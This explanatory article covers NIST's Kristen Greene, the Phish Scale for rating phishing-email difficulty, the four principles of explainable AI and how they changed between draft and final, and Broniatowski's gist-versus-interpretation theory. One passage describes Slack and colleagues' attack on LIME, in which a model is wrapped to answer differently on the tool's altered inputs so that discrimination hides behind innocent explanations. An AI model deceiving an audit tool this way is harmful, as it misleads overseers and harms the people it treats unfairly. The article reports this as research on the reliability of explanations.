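# Kristen Greene and NIST's human-centered approach to explainable AI

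## Who is Kristen Greene, and what does she mean by human-centered AI?

Kristen Greene is a cognitive scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. She studies how people interact with technology and the mistakes they make with it, in areas including phishing emails, voting systems and artificial intelligence. She and six co-authors wrote *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report NIST published in 2021. Its central idea is that an explanation of what an AI system did has to suit the person receiving it.

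NIST is a measurement institute whose staff develop standards, test methods and reference data. In AI, they work on how to tell whether a system is accurate, safe or explainable. NIST does not regulate AI companies. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a NIST report that Greene co-wrote, states that guidance of this kind is voluntary and creates no legal requirement. NIST's AI documents have influence only if people find them useful or other bodies adopt them.

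Explainable AI means AI systems that give evidence or reasons for their outputs or for how they work, and the research on building them. Suppose a bank's system turns down a loan application. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, and whether paying off a credit card would change the answer. The developer suspects that the model is relying on an error in the data, and wants to see how much each input mattered. A regulator may want to know whether refusals fall more heavily on one race or sex across thousands of cases. A table of input weights might satisfy the developer without helping the applicant understand the decision.

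Greene holds a doctorate in cognitive psychology from Rice University, where she specialized in human-computer interaction, the study of how people and computers work together. Before joining NIST, she did research in an attention and perception laboratory at the University of South Carolina and in the usability testing facility at NASA's Johnson Space Center. NIST's *Search Publications by* page lists 57 of her publications, including the federal guidelines on digital identity and interview studies of what firefighters, dispatchers and other first responders need from their radios and phones. The most recent, from February 2026, reports what election experts think of voting systems that let the public use cryptography to check the count. Most of the publications have several authors, so they are better evidence of what she works on than of which ideas are hers.

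Greene's work on AI came later. Slides from NIST (2024) show her on an AI team under Reva Schwartz, the lead author of the bias report, and in 2025 she co-wrote the pilot report of ARIA, a NIST program for evaluating AI applications. The biography for her 2024 talk *From Brain to Bytes* described her as leader of NIST's Visualization and Usability Group. NIST's *Human-Centered Technologies Group Staff* page, updated in April 2026, lists her as a cognitive scientist in that group, without a leader's title. Several colleagues appear in both groups, so the Human-Centered Technologies Group may well be the Visualization and Usability Group under a new name.

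### How the Phish Scale works

The fullest public example of Greene's method is about phishing, not explaining AI. In phishing, criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful attachment or giving away a password. Many employers train their staff by sending them harmless imitations and recording the click rate, the share of recipients who fall for each one. Security chiefs hope the rate will fall over the years, and when it fluctuates, they have trouble defending the training budget.

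Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, argued that organizations should expect click rates to vary, because some phishing emails are much harder to spot than others, and harder for some people than for others. They drew on an earlier NIST study, with Greene as first author, that followed exercises in one workplace for four and a half years. When an email's story matched an employee's job, as an unpaid invoice would for someone who pays invoices, the employee tended to notice what made it convincing and discount the warning signs. Other employees were more likely to notice the warning signs.

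The scale turns this finding into a procedure that a training manager can follow before sending anything. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) presents the current version and credits Greene as one of its developers.

The manager first counts the email's cues, which are features that might either reveal it as phishing or draw the reader in. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a link that hides its true address, a generic greeting and a threat. Every instance counts, so three spelling errors and two grammatical ones make five cues. Up to eight cues is "few", nine to fourteen is "some", and fifteen or more is "many". Readers have fewer chances to become suspicious when an email has fewer cues.

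Next comes the fit between the email's story and the recipients, which the guide calls premise alignment. The manager gives an even score from 0 to 8 to each of five elements:

1. how closely the email mimics a workplace process
2. how relevant it is to the recipients' work
3. how well it matches current events, inside or outside the workplace
4. how much people would worry about the consequences of not clicking
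5. how much training or warning they have had about this kind of email

The first four make the email harder to detect and the fifth makes it easier, so

premise alignment = (element 1 + element 2 + element 3 + element 4) − element 5.

The score ranges from −8 to 32. A score of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The manager then looks up the difficulty on a grid.

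| | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few cues (1–8)** | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| **Some cues (9–14)** | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| **Many cues (15+)** | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose an email about an unpaid invoice has eight cues. For a finance office, a manager might score the elements 8, 6, 6 and 4, then subtract 4 for training (these scores are invented). The total is 20, which is strong alignment, and the email rates as very difficult. For a group of chemists who never handle invoices, the scores might be 2, 0, 0 and 4, again with 4 subtracted for training. The total is then 2, which is weak alignment, and the same email rates as only moderately difficult. The rating therefore depends on the audience as well as the message.

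Steves and colleagues tried the first version of the scale, which had no alignment formula and relied on judgment, on seven exercises at NIST.

| Exercise | Recipients | Cues | Alignment | Rating | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoice | 73 | 8 | High | Very difficult | 20.5% |
| Safety notice from the "director" | 64 | 7 | High | Very difficult | 44% or 49% |
| Warning about web browsing | 73 | 14 | High | Very difficult | 44% or 49% |
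| New voicemail | 69 | 11 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 11.6% |
| Order confirmation | 66 | 18 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 9.1% |
| Security token | 5,024 | 12 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 8.7% |
| Valentine e-card | 4,977 | 13 | Low | Moderately to least difficult | 11.0% |

(The paper appears to have mixed up the figures for the safety notice and the browsing warning, so it is unclear which drew 44% and which 49%.)

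The invoice email went to a unit that handles ordering and invoices, shortly after a real unpaid invoice had put everyone there on alert. Fifteen of 73 people clicked. The security-token email told all staff that the devices they use to log in might be compromised, although roughly 43% of them had no such device, and 439 of 5,024 clicked. The finance unit's click rate was more than twice that of the institute as a whole, but the ratings suggest that this may reflect a much harder email rather than more careless staff. The ratings also help in interpreting a low click rate, which may only mean that the email was easy. Dawkins and Jacobs add that when many people click on an easy email, the audience may need more or different training.

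Seven exercises are modest evidence that the scale works. The three "very difficult" emails did draw the most clicks, but Steves and colleagues considered these same click rates when they chose the cut-offs for few, some and many cues, so part of the agreement comes from that choice. With one more cue, the browsing warning would have counted as only moderately difficult, even though more than four in ten people clicked. A larger share of staff clicked on the Valentine card, which the scale rates as the easiest of the seven, than on the security-token email. With some 5,000 recipients each, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

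The cue count is also odd because a cue can be a lure as well as a giveaway. One cue on the list is "mimics a work or business process," so a convincing imitation of office routine adds to the cue count, which makes the email look easier to spot, and also raises the alignment score, which makes it look harder. According to the 2019 paper, the scale ignores how noticeable each cue is and needs testing on more data. NIST (2020) announced a journal version by the same three authors and offered the scale to security professionals as a do-it-yourself tool.

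### From phishing to AI

The Phish Scale is a small example of human-centered design, which means designing and testing a system around the people who will use it, their tasks and their setting. In her talk *From Brain to Bytes*, Greene applied that approach to AI. The talk was a plenary session of C3E, a cybersecurity workshop with sponsors from the US National Security Agency. She gave it on 18 September 2024 at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. The date comes from SoS-VO's *2024 C3E Workshop Agenda* (2024). SoS-VO's *C3E 2024 One-Day Planning Meeting Agenda* (2024), for a meeting in Annapolis, Maryland, also lists the talk.

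Greene opens the abstract by asking what it means for AI to be human-centered and what the risks are if it is not. Her answer begins with a socio-technical approach, which she describes as "understanding humans and technology together in context". She then names two tenets of human-centered design that still hold for AI, "know thy user" and "context matters". The Phish Scale applies both. Scoring an email's alignment requires knowing what the recipients do all day, and an email about a Valentine's card fits its context better in late January than in July.

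To apply "know thy user" to AI, a design team has to study the people a system affects as well as those who use it. In the loan example, the user is probably a bank employee, while the applicant never uses the software but has the most to lose. Schwartz and colleagues similarly note in the bias report that AI systems affect many people who never agreed to it, for instance when they apply for an apartment or to a college.

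In the abstract, Greene also says that AI differs fundamentally from more traditional technologies, and that the differences create "unique measurement and evaluation challenges". She does not list the differences there, but her earlier work on the Phish Scale suggests one possibility. NIST could send much the same training email to 5,000 people, count its cues once and compare the results. A chatbot may give each of those people a different answer, depending on how they put the question, which leaves no single message to rate. This is an inference from her earlier work, and the abstract is too short to confirm it.

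Of the documents that carry Greene's name, the bias report explains the socio-technical approach most fully. She is the third of its six authors. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, such as a dataset that represents some groups badly, from human bias in the people who build and use a system and from systemic bias in institutions. They argue that efforts to fix biased AI have concentrated on data and algorithms and overlooked the other two sources. Their socio-technical approach considers the values and behavior that a dataset captures, the people who interact with the system, and the organizations that commission and deploy it. For the bank, that means looking beyond the model to who decided to automate loan decisions and what staff do when the system refuses a loan.

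Two weeks after NIST released the bias report in March 2022, Greene moderated a panel on a closely related subject. The panel was part of the second workshop on the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, which was still in preparation. The agenda from NIST (2022) lists the panel, on design approaches for AI, for the afternoon of Thursday 31 March, with the subtitle "Keeping Human Values and Ethics at the Core of AI Design". The panelists were Kathy Baxter of the software company Salesforce and Batya Friedman of the University of Washington, who is known for value sensitive design, a method for building human values into a technology from the start. The topic was how design techniques can help produce AI systems that are more closely connected to human values and less likely to do harm. Clarkson University's *Building the NIST AI Risk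 Management Framework* page links to videos of the event. The agenda gives only the topic and speakers, so it shows what Greene was working on but not what she thinks of Friedman's method or anyone else's.

Her public talks concern human-centered AI in this broad sense, and none appears to be specifically about explainable AI. NIST's January 2021 workshop on explainable AI would have been the obvious occasion for one, but the program on NIST's *Explainable AI Workshop* (2021) page does not list her as a speaker or moderator. It lists the electronic engineer P. Jonathon Phillips as presenting the draft of the four-principles report, and other NIST colleagues as moderating the panels. *NIST Explainable AI Workshop Summary*, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, does not list her as an author either. The final version of the four-principles report, published in September 2021, does.

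## What does NIST ask of an explanation, and what changed when Greene became an author?

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The output is whatever the system concludes or does, such as refusing a loan, recommending a film or steering a car. The process is the design and workflow behind it, including the documentation and the data that developers used. The authors accept that some AI systems may not need explanations. For those that do, they propose four principles:

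1. Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
2. Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
3. Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process or both.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

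NIST's example of knowledge limits is a system that names the species of bird in a photograph. With some invented details, the same example can illustrate the other three principles. Suppose a birdwatcher uploads a picture and the system answers only "cardinal". It fails the Explanation principle because it gives no reason. If it adds "because of the red crest", it passes, even if the reason is false or the birdwatcher cannot understand it, since this principle sets no standard of quality.

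Whether an explanation meets the Meaningful principle depends on who is reading it. A birdwatcher will understand a remark about a bird's crest but may learn nothing from a table of the model's internal values, which a developer might prefer. A person's needs also change as they gain experience with a system.

Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the answer is right. Suppose most of the cardinals in the training photographs were sitting in snow, and the system learned to look for snow. It may then identify a cardinal correctly but falsely give the crest as its reason. It may also mistake a robin in the snow for a cardinal but correctly report that it relied on the snow, so a developer learns what to fix.

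A system can reach its knowledge limits in two ways. If the user uploads a picture of an apple, the request is outside the system's domain, and the system should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the system should report that it found a bird but could not identify it. Boggs (2020), commenting on the draft for the technology contractor Leidos, objected that a blurry picture shows a lack of information rather than a lack of knowledge. Boggs suggested using a clear picture of a species missing from the training data instead. The final version keeps the blurry bird and does not add the missing species. That case is arguably harder, because a system that can only choose among the species it knows may confidently choose one of them when it sees a clear picture of a bird.

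Phillips and colleagues found so little work on evaluating knowledge limits that they left the topic out of their review of evaluation methods. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had argued in its comment that relevant research existed under other names, such as measuring uncertainty and detecting inputs unlike the training data. It also called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles.

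### Purpose and style

Because explanations have to differ, NIST describes them by purpose and style. Purpose is the reason someone asks for an explanation, or the question it should answer. Style is how the system delivers the explanation, and it has three elements.

The level of detail runs from sparse to extensive. The format may be a chart, written or spoken words, or an alert such as a siren. Interaction has three levels. A declarative explanation answers one fixed question, as when a loan system always prints the reason for a refusal. In a one-way interaction, the person can choose the question, such as by selecting which factors to plot. In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask for clarification or suggest other questions. In 2021 the authors knew of no system that could do this. Chatbots now do it routinely, although their fluent explanations of their own answers may still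 be inaccurate.

Two of the report's examples sit near opposite ends of the range.

| | Tornado warning | Debugging report |
|---|---|---|
| **Audience** | The public | Developers |
| **Purpose** | Getting people to act quickly | Finding out what went wrong |
| **Detail** | Two words | The system's internal steps, possibly at length |
| **Interaction** | Declarative | Two-way, if possible |
| **Format** | Alert | Whatever the developer prefers |

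The US National Weather Service's alert reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The authors count "Take Action" as the alert and "Tornado Warning" as the explanation. That explanation leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so by some measures it is not very accurate, but a long account of the radar data would slow people down. A little more information might still help people who have stopped responding after too many false alarms. A developer, by contrast, has time to read and needs the detail to decide what to do next.

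### Clear explanations can be inaccurate

The tornado warning is easy to understand because it leaves out so much technical detail. A full account would be more accurate but less useful to most people. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscience professor who describes a new finding in detail to a colleague, more simply to an undergraduate, and differently again to family and friends. They therefore allow flexibility in how to measure explanation accuracy, but do not say how much an explanation can omit and still be accurate.

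NIST treats both missing detail and false reasons under explanation accuracy, but they are different faults. Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "Your debts are too high for your income." If debt decided the case, the sentence is a fair summary, even if the model weighed forty other factors. If the model actually relied on the applicant's address, the sentence is just as clear but false. Asking applicants whether they understood it would not reveal the difference, so someone has to compare the explanation with what the model does.

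A developer can deliberately make even that comparison fail. The report describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME, a popular tool that explains a decision by feeding the model slightly altered copies of the input and observing how the output changes. They wrapped a model in code that kept its decisions on real data but changed its answers to the altered copies. A lender could use such a wrapper to discriminate against real applicants while LIME reported innocent reasons, which might still be meaningful to their audience.

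### What changed between the draft and the final version

NIST released *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* in August 2020 (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020). Its record lists five authors: P. Jonathon Phillips, Carina Hahn, Peter Fontana, David Broniatowski and Mark Przybocki. Phillips and colleagues published the final version on 29 September 2021, with Amy Yates and Kristen Greene as additional authors. ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020) reprinted the draft's opening pages, which can be compared closely with the final version.

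| | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | Reasons for "all outputs" | Reasons for "outputs and/or processes" |
| **Meaningful** | Understandable to "individual users" | Understandable to "the intended consumer(s)" |
| **Explanation accuracy** | Reflects the process for generating the output | Reflects the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process |
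| **Knowledge limits** | Designed conditions *or* sufficient confidence | Designed conditions *and* sufficient confidence |
| **Output** | The result of a query | An outcome or an action |
| **Kinds of explanation** | Five categories | Purpose and style |

The new wording of the Explanation principle is both broader and weaker. It is broader because it covers how people built and trained a system. The Future of Life Institute had given the example of a system trained on cardinal photographs that were all low-resolution summer shots and on sharp winter photographs of a similar species. The system may misidentify a cardinal in winter, and knowing where the photographs came from helps explain the mistake. The wording is weaker partly because NIST removed the word "all". IEEE (2020), the engineers' professional association, had pointed out that explaining every decision may be impractical for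 systems such as lane assistance, which make decisions continuously. The phrase "and/or" also weakens the principle, because a bank could satisfy it by documenting its model without telling any applicant why it refused them.

"Individual users" might have excluded a loan applicant, who never uses the bank's software, whereas "intended consumer(s)" can include anyone who receives an explanation. However, somebody has to decide whom the explanation is intended for, and a bank that intends its explanations only for its own loan officers could meet the definition.

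Replacing "or" with "and" in the principle on knowledge limits closed a loophole. Under the draft's wording, a bird classifier that was 99% sure an apple was a robin could have given that answer, because confidence alone was enough. The team probably meant "and" all along. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) quotes the draft's advice that a system with too little confidence should not give the user a decision.

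The draft's five categories of explanation were user benefit, societal acceptance, regulatory and compliance, system development, and owner benefit. They mix audiences with goals, and one explanation can belong to several. An explanation of why a bank refused a loan might inform the applicant, satisfy a regulator and help a developer. Purpose and style separate why someone wants the explanation from how the system gives it. The final abstract still lists five categories and includes "individual users", so the team apparently did not finish updating it.

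The introduction changed too. In the draft, the authors described their principles as a way to organize and review existing work on explainable AI. In the final version, they describe them as "organized around the humans that consume the explanations" and write that an account of a good explanation has to be human-centered because people are the ones who use explanations. They also added an opening story about one author's father, who came to trust his cancer treatment because his oncologist explained it well. They do not say which author's father he was.

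### Did Greene make these changes?

The idea that explanations must suit their recipients was in the report before Greene, whose field is human-centered design, was listed as an author. The draft's abstract already included the statement that "one size fits all explanations do not exist". In NIST's news release about the draft, Phillips said that an explanation that satisfies an engineer might not work for someone with a different background. He compared doctors and patients to Spock and Kirk of *Star Trek*, saying that a doctor may need only Spock's technical reasons for a treatment, while the patient wants to hear from Kirk how it relates to his life. Hahn, the draft's second author, is a social scientist, so the team already included someone who studies people.

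The public also asked for many of the changes. NIST lists 54 entries from people and organizations that commented on the draft. Microsoft (2020) urged the team to start with who needs to understand a system and why, and to clarify whether "user" meant the person using the AI or the person it affects. It also called a human-centered approach "crucial" to designing and evaluating ways to make AI understandable. The final version adopted the term "human-centered" eleven months later.

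Other comments match the revisions closely. Boggs wrote that the five "types" of explanation were really purposes, and found the draft's definition of output too narrow to cover robots and self-driving cars. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the definition to include actions, with a self-driving car as the example, and asked the team to cite model cards, short documents describing a model. The final version makes all these changes. Two days after the draft came out, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London complained that it ignored UK guidance on explaining AI decisions, which Leslie had co-written, and suggested that the guidance might have enriched the draft (Leslie, 2020, *ICO/Turing Institute national UK guidance on AI explainability*). The final version cites the guidance and notes its distinction between explaining outcomes and explaining processes.

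The commenters disagreed. IEEE's policy committee argued against arranging explanations by audience and proposed a fixed list of information that every system should be able to supply, covering its reasons, who is responsible for it, its data, its safety and its impact. Organizations could then decide how much of it to give to whom. The final version followed Microsoft in putting the audience first. Robert Hoffman of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition rejected the whole scheme. In a short email, *NIST Draft on Explainability* (2020), he called each of the four principles "a myth" but gave no argument that the team could have answered.

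NIST then held an online workshop on 26–28 January 2021. According to NIST's summary, 920 people registered and 563 attended. Leslie, Patrick Hall of the firm bnh.ai and Frank Torres, who had sent Microsoft's comment, sat on panels. Panelists stressed the need to know "who is explaining what to whom". One of the three panels covered managing the risks of explainable AI, a subject that had no section in the draft but has one in the final version.

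Yates, one of the two new authors, moderated a panel and gave closing remarks during the consultation. Greene is not on the published agenda, but she could have led one of the small-group discussions, since the summary does not name the five people who did.

Greene could still have been responsible for the human-centered wording. A comment that matches a revision did not necessarily cause it, and someone on the team had to decide which suggestions to accept and write the new text. The final version credits commenters and workshop participants with shaping the paper but does not identify who wrote each part, so Greene may have done much of that work or very little. Her name on the paper shows that she stood behind the human-centered wording. The wording appeared when she became an author, but that timing does not show that she wrote it.

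### Is accuracy more important than explanation?

The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank that favors policies to encourage data-driven technology, argued that the draft exaggerated how much explanations matter to trust. It gave the hypothetical example of two systems that predict rain, one that is right nine times out of ten but gives no reasons, and another that is right seven times out of ten and lists the factors it used. The Center thought people might trust the more accurate one more.

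It supported this with a 2019 study by Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues, in which 327 participants judged systems for detecting offensive tweets. According to the Center, people generally trusted a system more when it was more accurate. With a highly accurate system, any explanation lowered trust, accurate or not. With a moderately accurate one, an accurate explanation made no difference to trust, but a less accurate one lowered it. People distrusted the inaccurate system whatever explanation it gave. The Center suggests that new information makes people question their understanding of a system that was working well.

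These results challenge the assumption that explaining a system makes people trust it. Explanations may still be important, because lower trust is sometimes the right result. A developer who learns that a bird classifier relies on snow should trust it less. IEEE said in its comment that the aim is to calibrate people's trust, which includes telling them when not to trust a system. A loan applicant who is refused may also want a reason, even if the bank's system is very accurate overall, because their case could be one of its mistakes.

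The study does not support the Center's further suggestion that false explanations would have trouble misleading people about highly accurate systems. The Center based this on participants' distrust of the inaccurate system regardless of its explanations, but that finding concerns inaccurate systems. A false explanation might hide that a system treats one group unfairly even though it is accurate on average.

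The final version partly accommodates the Center. Its executive summary lists accuracy among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it drops a clause the Center had criticized about the public holding manufacturers and programmers responsible for meeting social goals. But the shorter list of trust properties in the introduction still leaves out accuracy, and the final version does not cite the 2019 study. It also keeps the assumption that failing to give reasons can affect trust.

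### Explanations as a legal right

In *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, Burt and Hall (2020) objected that the draft treated explanations mainly as a way to foster trust and neglected their role in letting people contest decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act require financial institutions to send consumers an "adverse action notice" after a negative credit decision. Burt and Hall expected appeals based on these notices to become a main use of explainable AI. They also pointed to the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, which calls for rigorous documentation of predictive models.

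They also asked NIST for ways to measure the accuracy of explanations. In their experience, major lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation method, only to learn that it was inaccurate or that regulators would not accept it. They suggested testing a method on simulated data, where the true reasons for each outcome are known. They also suggested making a small change to the model and checking whether the explanations changed dramatically. If so, a lender could hardly rely on the explanations to tell a customer why it had refused credit.

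The Center for Data Innovation had asked the team to remove the Fair Credit Reporting Act from a footnote, arguing that the act does not require credit reporting agencies to give the reasoning behind their decisions. Burt and Hall were writing about lenders, so the two comments do not necessarily conflict.

Phillips and colleagues kept the footnote. In the new section on risk, they say that explanations may be needed to comply with the Fair Credit Reporting Act and European data protection law, and they use SR 11-7 to describe how a faulty or misused model can do harm. They review ways of measuring explanation accuracy, including one from a paper that Burt and Hall had recommended. In their conclusion, they mention that explanations can help people appeal. But they include little of the legal analysis that Burt and Hall wanted. They repeatedly use a loan decision as an example but don't mention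 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the notice that a refused applicant should receive.

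## Why would two people need different explanations of the same output?

Five months before the four-principles report, NIST published a companion report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). It opens with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and quotes the regulation under the act, which requires lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Broniatowski then asks how such a description can make sense to people with different goals, education and personalities.

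He argues that people may need two different things. An explanation describes how a system produced its output, while an interpretation describes what the output means for the decision someone has to make. Which one a person prefers to rely on depends partly on their skills, experience and temperament.

### Gist and verbatim representations

The argument draws mainly on fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed. According to the theory, people store the same information in several forms at once. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of rain at the beach at 6.1342%. A reader stores a verbatim representation, which is the figure itself, and a gist representation, such as "essentially no chance of rain". The reader forms both in parallel instead of deriving the gist from the stored figure, and the gist draws on what the reader already knows about weather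 and beaches.

Gists also come at different levels of precision. The simplest are categories, such as "some" or "none", followed by orderings, such as "more" or "less". People prefer to decide using the least precise representation that still meaningfully distinguishes their options. If one beach has a 2% chance of rain and another has 40%, "essentially none" against "some" is enough to choose. If the chances are 30% and 60%, both beaches have some chance of rain, so the person compares them as "less" and "more". Exact figures become useful when the choice involves a trade-off, such as whether a drier beach is worth a longer drive.

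A gist leads to a decision only when the person attaches a value to it, for example that a dry beach is fun and a wet one is not. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known problem shows how much this can matter. A disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, and most people choose the certain option. When the same programs are described by deaths, with 400 certain to die in the first, most people choose the gamble. Fuzzy-trace theory explains the switch by the categories people compare. They prefer "some people live" to "some live or none do", but they prefer "some die or none do" to "some people die".

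But Broniatowski argues that an educated gist can be better than the raw number, and gives the example of several invented classifiers that label online accounts malicious or harmless. One is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would prefer the first. A computer scientist would notice that a coin toss gets 50% when the two kinds of account are equally common, so the first classifier has "essentially no" accuracy. Reversing all the second classifier's answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

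The point is sound, but the figures in his table are inconsistent. The table also gives the second classifier a recall of 0.897 (the share of malicious accounts it catches) and a precision of 0.563 (the share of flagged accounts that are malicious). For every 1,000 malicious accounts, it would catch 897, miss 103 and wrongly flag about 696 harmless ones. Even if there were no other accounts, it would be right about 53% of the time, so an accuracy of 26.7% is impossible. The text also says two classifiers have equal F1 scores, a measure that combines precision and recall, but the table lists them as 0.692 and 0.718.

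### From gist to interpretation

If people base decisions on gists, and don't derive those gists from the details, more detail about a system may not help them decide. They may also understand what an output means without knowing how the system works. Broniatowski therefore treats explanation and interpretation as separate design requirements. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

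His fullest example is a system that advises physicians on antibiotics for upper respiratory infections. It uses logistic regression, which gives each symptom a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability:

total = baseline + (weight 1 × symptom 1) + (weight 2 × symptom 2) + …

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose the baseline is −2, fever adds 1, swollen lymph nodes add 0.5, a cough subtracts 1.2 and a runny nose subtracts 0.8 (these weights are invented). A patient with all four symptoms scores −2.5, which gives a 7.6% chance that the illness is bacterial. In Broniatowski's example, the recommendation for a 5% to 10% chance is "No further testing nor antibiotics". An explanation only lists the weights and symptoms and shows the calculation.

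An interpretation gives different reasons for the same recommendation. Antibiotics have a "virtually nil" chance of helping, could cause uncomfortable side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance if used unnecessarily. A physician can weigh these reasons without knowing what logistic regression is.

However, a 5% to 10% chance means that between one in twenty and one in ten such patients have a bacterial illness. A cautious physician could reasonably call that "some chance", decide it is "better to be safe than sorry" and prescribe antibiotics. Broniatowski acknowledges that an expert might do this, for instance if a patient is especially prone to bacterial infection. So the same number supports two gists that lead to opposite decisions, and whoever writes the interpretation largely determines the choice. Broniatowski proposes eliciting values from users and gists from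 experts, but a patient with a sore throat and an official worried about resistance may have different values.

Broniatowski, Caliskan and colleagues (2019) made an earlier version of the argument in *Comments in response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology Request*, using the example of a system that recommends whom a company should hire. A detailed explanation might tell a rejected candidate that their application fell on the wrong side of a boundary in a high-dimensional space. The gist would be that they "didn't make the cut", perhaps with a chart comparing them to an ideal candidate to show what they could improve. If the model used race and gender as inputs, the explanation about the boundary would stay the same and would miss the new gist, which is that the company may be breaking discrimination law.

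### How people differ

One difference Broniatowski describes is numeracy, or mathematical ability. Numerate people can make sense of percentages and fractions, which makes them less prone to statistical biases. Another is need for cognition, the inclination to make a mental effort. People who score highly on it are more likely to give consistent answers to differently worded versions of the same risk problem, presumably because they notice that the versions match. Broniatowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that numerate people are able to check some algorithms' output, while people with a high need for cognition want to check it.

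Experts tend to rely more on gist than novices do within their own field, because they know which details to ignore. NASA engineers, for example, sort decisions about launching cargo missions into "costly" and "costless". Expert tennis players are more likely to justify a shot by the goals of the game, while novices concentrate on the mechanics of hitting it. This is compatible with the findings on numeracy, since a numerate expert may be able to follow every coefficient and still base a decision on a simple category.

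Relying on gist can also bias decisions, though. Broniatowski cites work by Reyna and colleagues (2014) in which intelligence agents showed larger decision biases than college students. An interpretation that suits an expert's way of thinking could also reinforce the expert's mistakes.

These differences suggest at least three audiences for the antibiotics system. A developer with no medical training can use the coefficients to check whether the system meets an accuracy target, but may not realize what a missed infection means for a patient. A physician with no training in machine learning would probably find the coefficients confusing and want the result in clinical terms. A developer who also knows medicine can relate the coefficients to their clinical meaning. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability will apply to everyone. He suggests defining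 measures for each intended audience, based on its members' likely skills and personality traits, but does not construct any himself.

### The criticism of LIME and SHAP

Much of the software for explaining AI was designed for developers. LIME, the tool that Slack and colleagues tricked, fits a simple model to a complicated one's behavior around a single case. SHAP, another popular tool, scores each input by how far it pushed a particular prediction up or down. In a well-known example, similar to the cardinal classifier that had learned to look for snow, a classifier labeled a picture of a husky as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow in the background.

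Broniatowski accepts that these tools can help with debugging, but he has two objections, the first about accuracy. LIME describes a substitute model whose results merely correlate with the original's, so it cannot show whether the classifier would do well on pictures without snow. SHAP likewise doesn't provide enough information to work out when its scores stop applying. People tend to see causes where there are only correlations, and may trust the results beyond the cases where they apply.

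His second objection is that the tools leave the user to supply the meaning, and he extends it to models simple enough to read directly. One such model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they found the reason for the prediction. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than average. The model revealed the pattern, but only someone with medical knowledge could see that treating patients with asthma as low-risk would be disastrous.

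The husky example also shows that explanation and interpretation can overlap. "It was looking at the snow" describes the mechanism, but a park ranger with no technical training can also learn from it not to rely on the label. Broniatowski allows for this when he writes that the dichotomy "is not absolute" and that an end user might respond to an explanation of a biased system by giving up on it.

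### Three NIST documents, two vocabularies

Greene's connection to this theory is indirect. Broniatowski wrote the psychological-foundations report alone, and he thanks Reyna and three of his co-authors on the four-principles report (Phillips, Hahn and Przybocki), but not Greene. In the four-principles report, Phillips and colleagues summarize his distinction in a review of other people's ideas and cite him for the conclusion that output should be tailored to different types of users. They also cite a 2018 paper by Broniatowski and Reyna when they say that people's psychological differences and experience affect what they find meaningful. Greene co-wrote that report, but this is weaker evidence that she supports the theory than if she had argued for it herself.

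The two reports do not use the same vocabulary, although they share an author.

| | How the system produced the output | What the output means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Broniatowski and colleagues, 2019** | Verbatim explanation | Gist explanation |
| **Psychological-foundations report, April 2021** | Explanation | Interpretation |
| **Four-principles report, September 2021** | Explanation | Explanation |
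| **Risk Management Framework, January 2023** | Explainability | Interpretability |

The difference affects what counts as accurate. The antibiotics model calculates the chance of a bacterial illness from symptoms, and its inputs don't include side effects or resistance. If the system gave a physician resistance as its reason for advising against antibiotics, it could violate the principle of explanation accuracy, even though resistance is a good reason not to prescribe them. Broniatowski avoids the problem by judging an interpretation against the system's purpose. A designer who uses one word for both would have to make clear which statements describe the model and which are reasons for following its advice.

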